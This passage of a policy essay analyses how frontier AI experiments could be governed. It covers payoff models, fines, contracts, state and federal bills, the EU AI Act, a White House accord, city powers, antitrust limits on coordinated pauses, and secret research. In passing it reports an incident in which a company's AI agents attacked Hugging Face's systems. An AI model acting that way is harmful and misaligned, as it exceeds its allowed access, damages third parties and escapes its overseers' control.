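If the committee has power over A alone, A ends up with −1 and B with 5. The public benefits somewhat because the number of dangerous experiments falls from two to one, but A has a strong reason to refuse such a committee.

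A rule for both companies works only if somebody can detect and punish violations. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, a company that continues loses an extra *qF* on average, so it does better by stopping when *qF* is greater than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4 units. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20, more than three times the value of the entire market.

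Two companies might also cooperate without fines if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. A company that cheats gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. A company does at least as well by cooperating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if the first company to build a far more capable system gets a permanent lead, it may not care about later rounds.

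The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think the experiment is. If A expected to lose more than 3 units from its own experiment, it would stop without any rule. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its own researchers' concerns, so developers sometimes restrain themselves. A committee needs outside force mainly when it sees a serious danger and the company doesn't.

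### Contracts, money and customers

A company can bind itself by writing a committee's powers into its charter or signing a contract with it. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware are unusually strong because two state governments can enforce them. If a company broke an ordinary contract with a committee, the committee would have trouble proving that it had lost any money. The contract could name a sum that the company forfeits if it ignores an order to stop, though courts often refuse to enforce sums that look like punishments.

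A contract can cover any stage of research and give the public any role the company accepts, but it binds only the companies that sign.

Biosafety committees got much of their power from funders, since the NIH could withdraw a university's grants. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can usually replace a reluctant investor. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it for misleading them about its safety arrangements, but a company that was honest about those arrangements could still take enormous risks.

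Insurers could refuse to cover a test that a committee had rejected, much as the nuclear industry's insurer charges more for badly run plants. This might work for risks such as stolen data or damaged servers. An insurer has less reason to worry about a catastrophe, because it never pays more than the policy limit. A rich developer could also go without insurance.

Governments have more influence as customers. A state could refuse to buy AI products from companies that don't accept a committee's decisions about their research, which would give voters an indirect say. A developer might still choose to lose those contracts if it thought winning the AI race was worth more.

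### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some research before release. But companies do their own checks, and while the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, the law doesn't let it halt a test. Members of the public can report incidents and read what the companies publish.

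New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

Two other Californian bills focused on who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would help developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not require developers to hire an auditor.

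States also face pressure not to act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could apply the same rule to every American developer, which is the change needed according to the payoff table. The leading proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and counts later retraining towards that total. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, take in more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI. *Congress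 moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five such developers.

Each of these companies would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Verifiers could see unredacted records, examine systems and talk to staff, and they would review the internal use of models as well as products. They would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifiers would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate.

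This would give outsiders a legal right to an answer, which METR's staff inside Anthropic do not have. The right to stop work would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

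The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An official who learned of OpenAI's misjudged alert of 27 June would have struggled to show that the test was about to cause harm on that scale. The company might have had to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. Verifiers could also have issued a special report, but the follow-up between them, the company and the government could take three weeks, a week longer than OpenAI's agents took to reach Hugging Face.

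Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A committee that set conditions before an experiment could be one such way. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) explains that a second bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Without that ability, a company could not obey an emergency order.

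The fines may be too small to make a large company obey. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could decide that winning the race is worth even the larger fine. Wilfully defying an order would also be a crime, and the prospect of prosecution might influence executives more than the fines.

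The public would have little part in this. Anyone could report an incident confidentially, but the government would only have to review reports from companies. People could read redacted versions of the verifiers' findings, and state attorneys general or federal officials could challenge excessive redactions. Lay people would not help decide how much risk is acceptable, although the bill makes this a question of values by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress could let a citizens' assembly set the acceptable level of risk and leave the technical checks to the licensed verifiers.

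Giving one politician the right to stop work also creates a problem of trust. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, but a company facing an order, or a resident hoping for one, would want to know that the official had no such financial interests.

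Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill because the present Congress ends then.

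### The European Union's AI Act

European Union law already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they trained the models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

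A fine that grows with revenue is harder for a rich company to ignore. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, as much as 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine.

But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the law might not cover a research model that a company never meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

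A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and civil society groups sit on an advisory forum, but neither body can approve or refuse an experiment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also promises that an internal team will check these controls and an independent outsider will assess them. Under the accord, a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

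As written, this covers research before release better than the European law does, but companies choose their own evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the fourth promise may change little there.

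The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and nobody can fine a company for breaking it. An earlier American agreement had the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models, but the announcement named no consequence for ignoring the results (Haven, 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*).

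A public promise still has some value. A company that ignores an auditor now breaks its word to the president and its customers, and the accord acknowledges that lawmakers may later turn its steps into law. But while the accord calls on all six companies to stop, it barely lowers the payoff for continuing in the payoff table.

It gives the public no role. A separate federal task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations for a report due within 120 days of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). These groups will be able to comment on general policy, but not on any company's experiments.

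### What could a city do today?

The Cambridge council could turn its board's advice into an ordinance in 1977 because Massachusetts gave towns broad powers over public health. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not easily do the same, because California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Cities in other states have only the powers those states give them.

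A city's most direct power is over buildings. A developer that wants a new data centre may need permission for the site, the electricity supply and the backup generators, and residents can often speak at a public hearing first. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that even the White House's March 2026 plan to override state AI laws would leave in place zoning rules on where AI infrastructure can go.

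But zoning deals with land use. A council could probably refuse a permit for a data centre because of its noise or water demand, but a court might not let it refuse one because of the experiments the tenant might run.

A council might get more by bargaining. A company that wants local support could sign a contract promising residents regular visits, a list of the kinds of hazardous tests it runs on site, and a phone call after any incident. The city could also appoint its own residents' board to question the company in public, as Cambridge did. The company might refuse to answer, but residents would see that it had refused.

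Federal law could remove some of these options. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The sponsor of the failed Utah bill told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

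The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is narrower. It would stop states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities, from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. A city ordinance that made a developer submit to a residents' safety committee would probably count as outside auditing. A research institute quoted by Capitol Releases supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

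Trahan proposed a different rule, "floor preemption", on 19 November. It would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. This would matter for a local committee, which might be stricter than federal verifiers about some tests and less thorough about others. The full text was not yet public at the end of November, so it was unclear how the rule would treat cities.

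Companies want a single national rule partly because it is cheaper to follow than fifty different ones. A better reason, shown in the payoff table, is that a strict rule in one city puts developers there at a disadvantage to everyone else. But a weak national rule that also banned stricter local ones would let dangerous experiments continue everywhere. A federal minimum that allowed stricter local rules would reduce both problems, though developers could still move hazardous tests out of the strictest places.

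### Antitrust law and agreements to pause

Without a law, the leading developers could try to escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to stop together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training and releasing it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models and hold back related research. Everyone resumes only after somebody has studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

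In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. But Alaga and Schuett left open what result should trigger a pause and which models count as similar. A developer would have an interest in arguing that its model was different.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Such agreements usually raise prices and deprive customers of better products, and companies have often defended them by claiming to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. A court might also reject a safety argument from AI companies that agreed to delay their models, even if the danger was real. A committee that the companies set up together would have the same problem, because a promise to obey it could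 count as a promise not to compete.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which carry different legal risks:

- **Each company decides for itself.** Public pressure is the only force behind the pause. If the companies really make separate decisions, this is the safest version under antitrust law, but it does least to change the payoffs.
- **The companies sign an agreement.** They can hold one another to it, and this is the version most likely to break the law.
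- **They all hire the same auditor.** Each contract allows the auditor to warn the other clients and requires the company to pause when any client's model fails. Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns, but a court might still find that the companies had used the auditor to make a deal with each other.
- **The law requires the tests and the pause.** The companies then have no need to agree on anything, and the government can punish those that continue.

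The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a letter saying it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The letter would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, since states and private companies could still sue. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for pauses that a public body had ordered or approved. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices or customers, and each pause should end on a fixed date unless the public body renewed it. Otherwise, the largest companies could use safety as an excuse to hold back smaller ones.

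### Moving away or working in secret

A developer that dislikes a rule can move the experiment, but moving to another American state would not exempt it from the FRONTIER Act, which applies to any company in interstate or foreign commerce. An emergency order would also bind the company's affiliates and successors, so the company could not avoid the order by handing the model to a subsidiary.

Moving abroad is harder than renting computers in another state, because the company would need many advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and staff willing to go. It would also want to keep selling to its old customers, so a country with a large market can make sales conditional on how the company does its research elsewhere, as the European Union partly does. But such a condition has little effect on a company whose research model is never sold and is valuable because it helps to build the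 next one.

A company could also stay where it is and hide the work, for instance by describing a hazardous test as routine. Few people may need to know about a single experiment, though a large training run leaves more evidence in electricity use, chip purchases and staff records. The detection rate *q* would depend heavily on employees, who can explain what the records mean. Protecting employees who speak to a regulator might therefore do more to make companies obey than a higher fine would, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

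Governments can do secret research too. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so verifiers would have no duty to report a danger from the government's use of a model.

Two countries can face the same payoffs as companies A and B, but no court can fine a country for continuing the research. Each country can only threaten to resume its own research or do something worse. This is why Plan A relies on American and Chinese inspectors and lets each side destroy the other's computing capacity.
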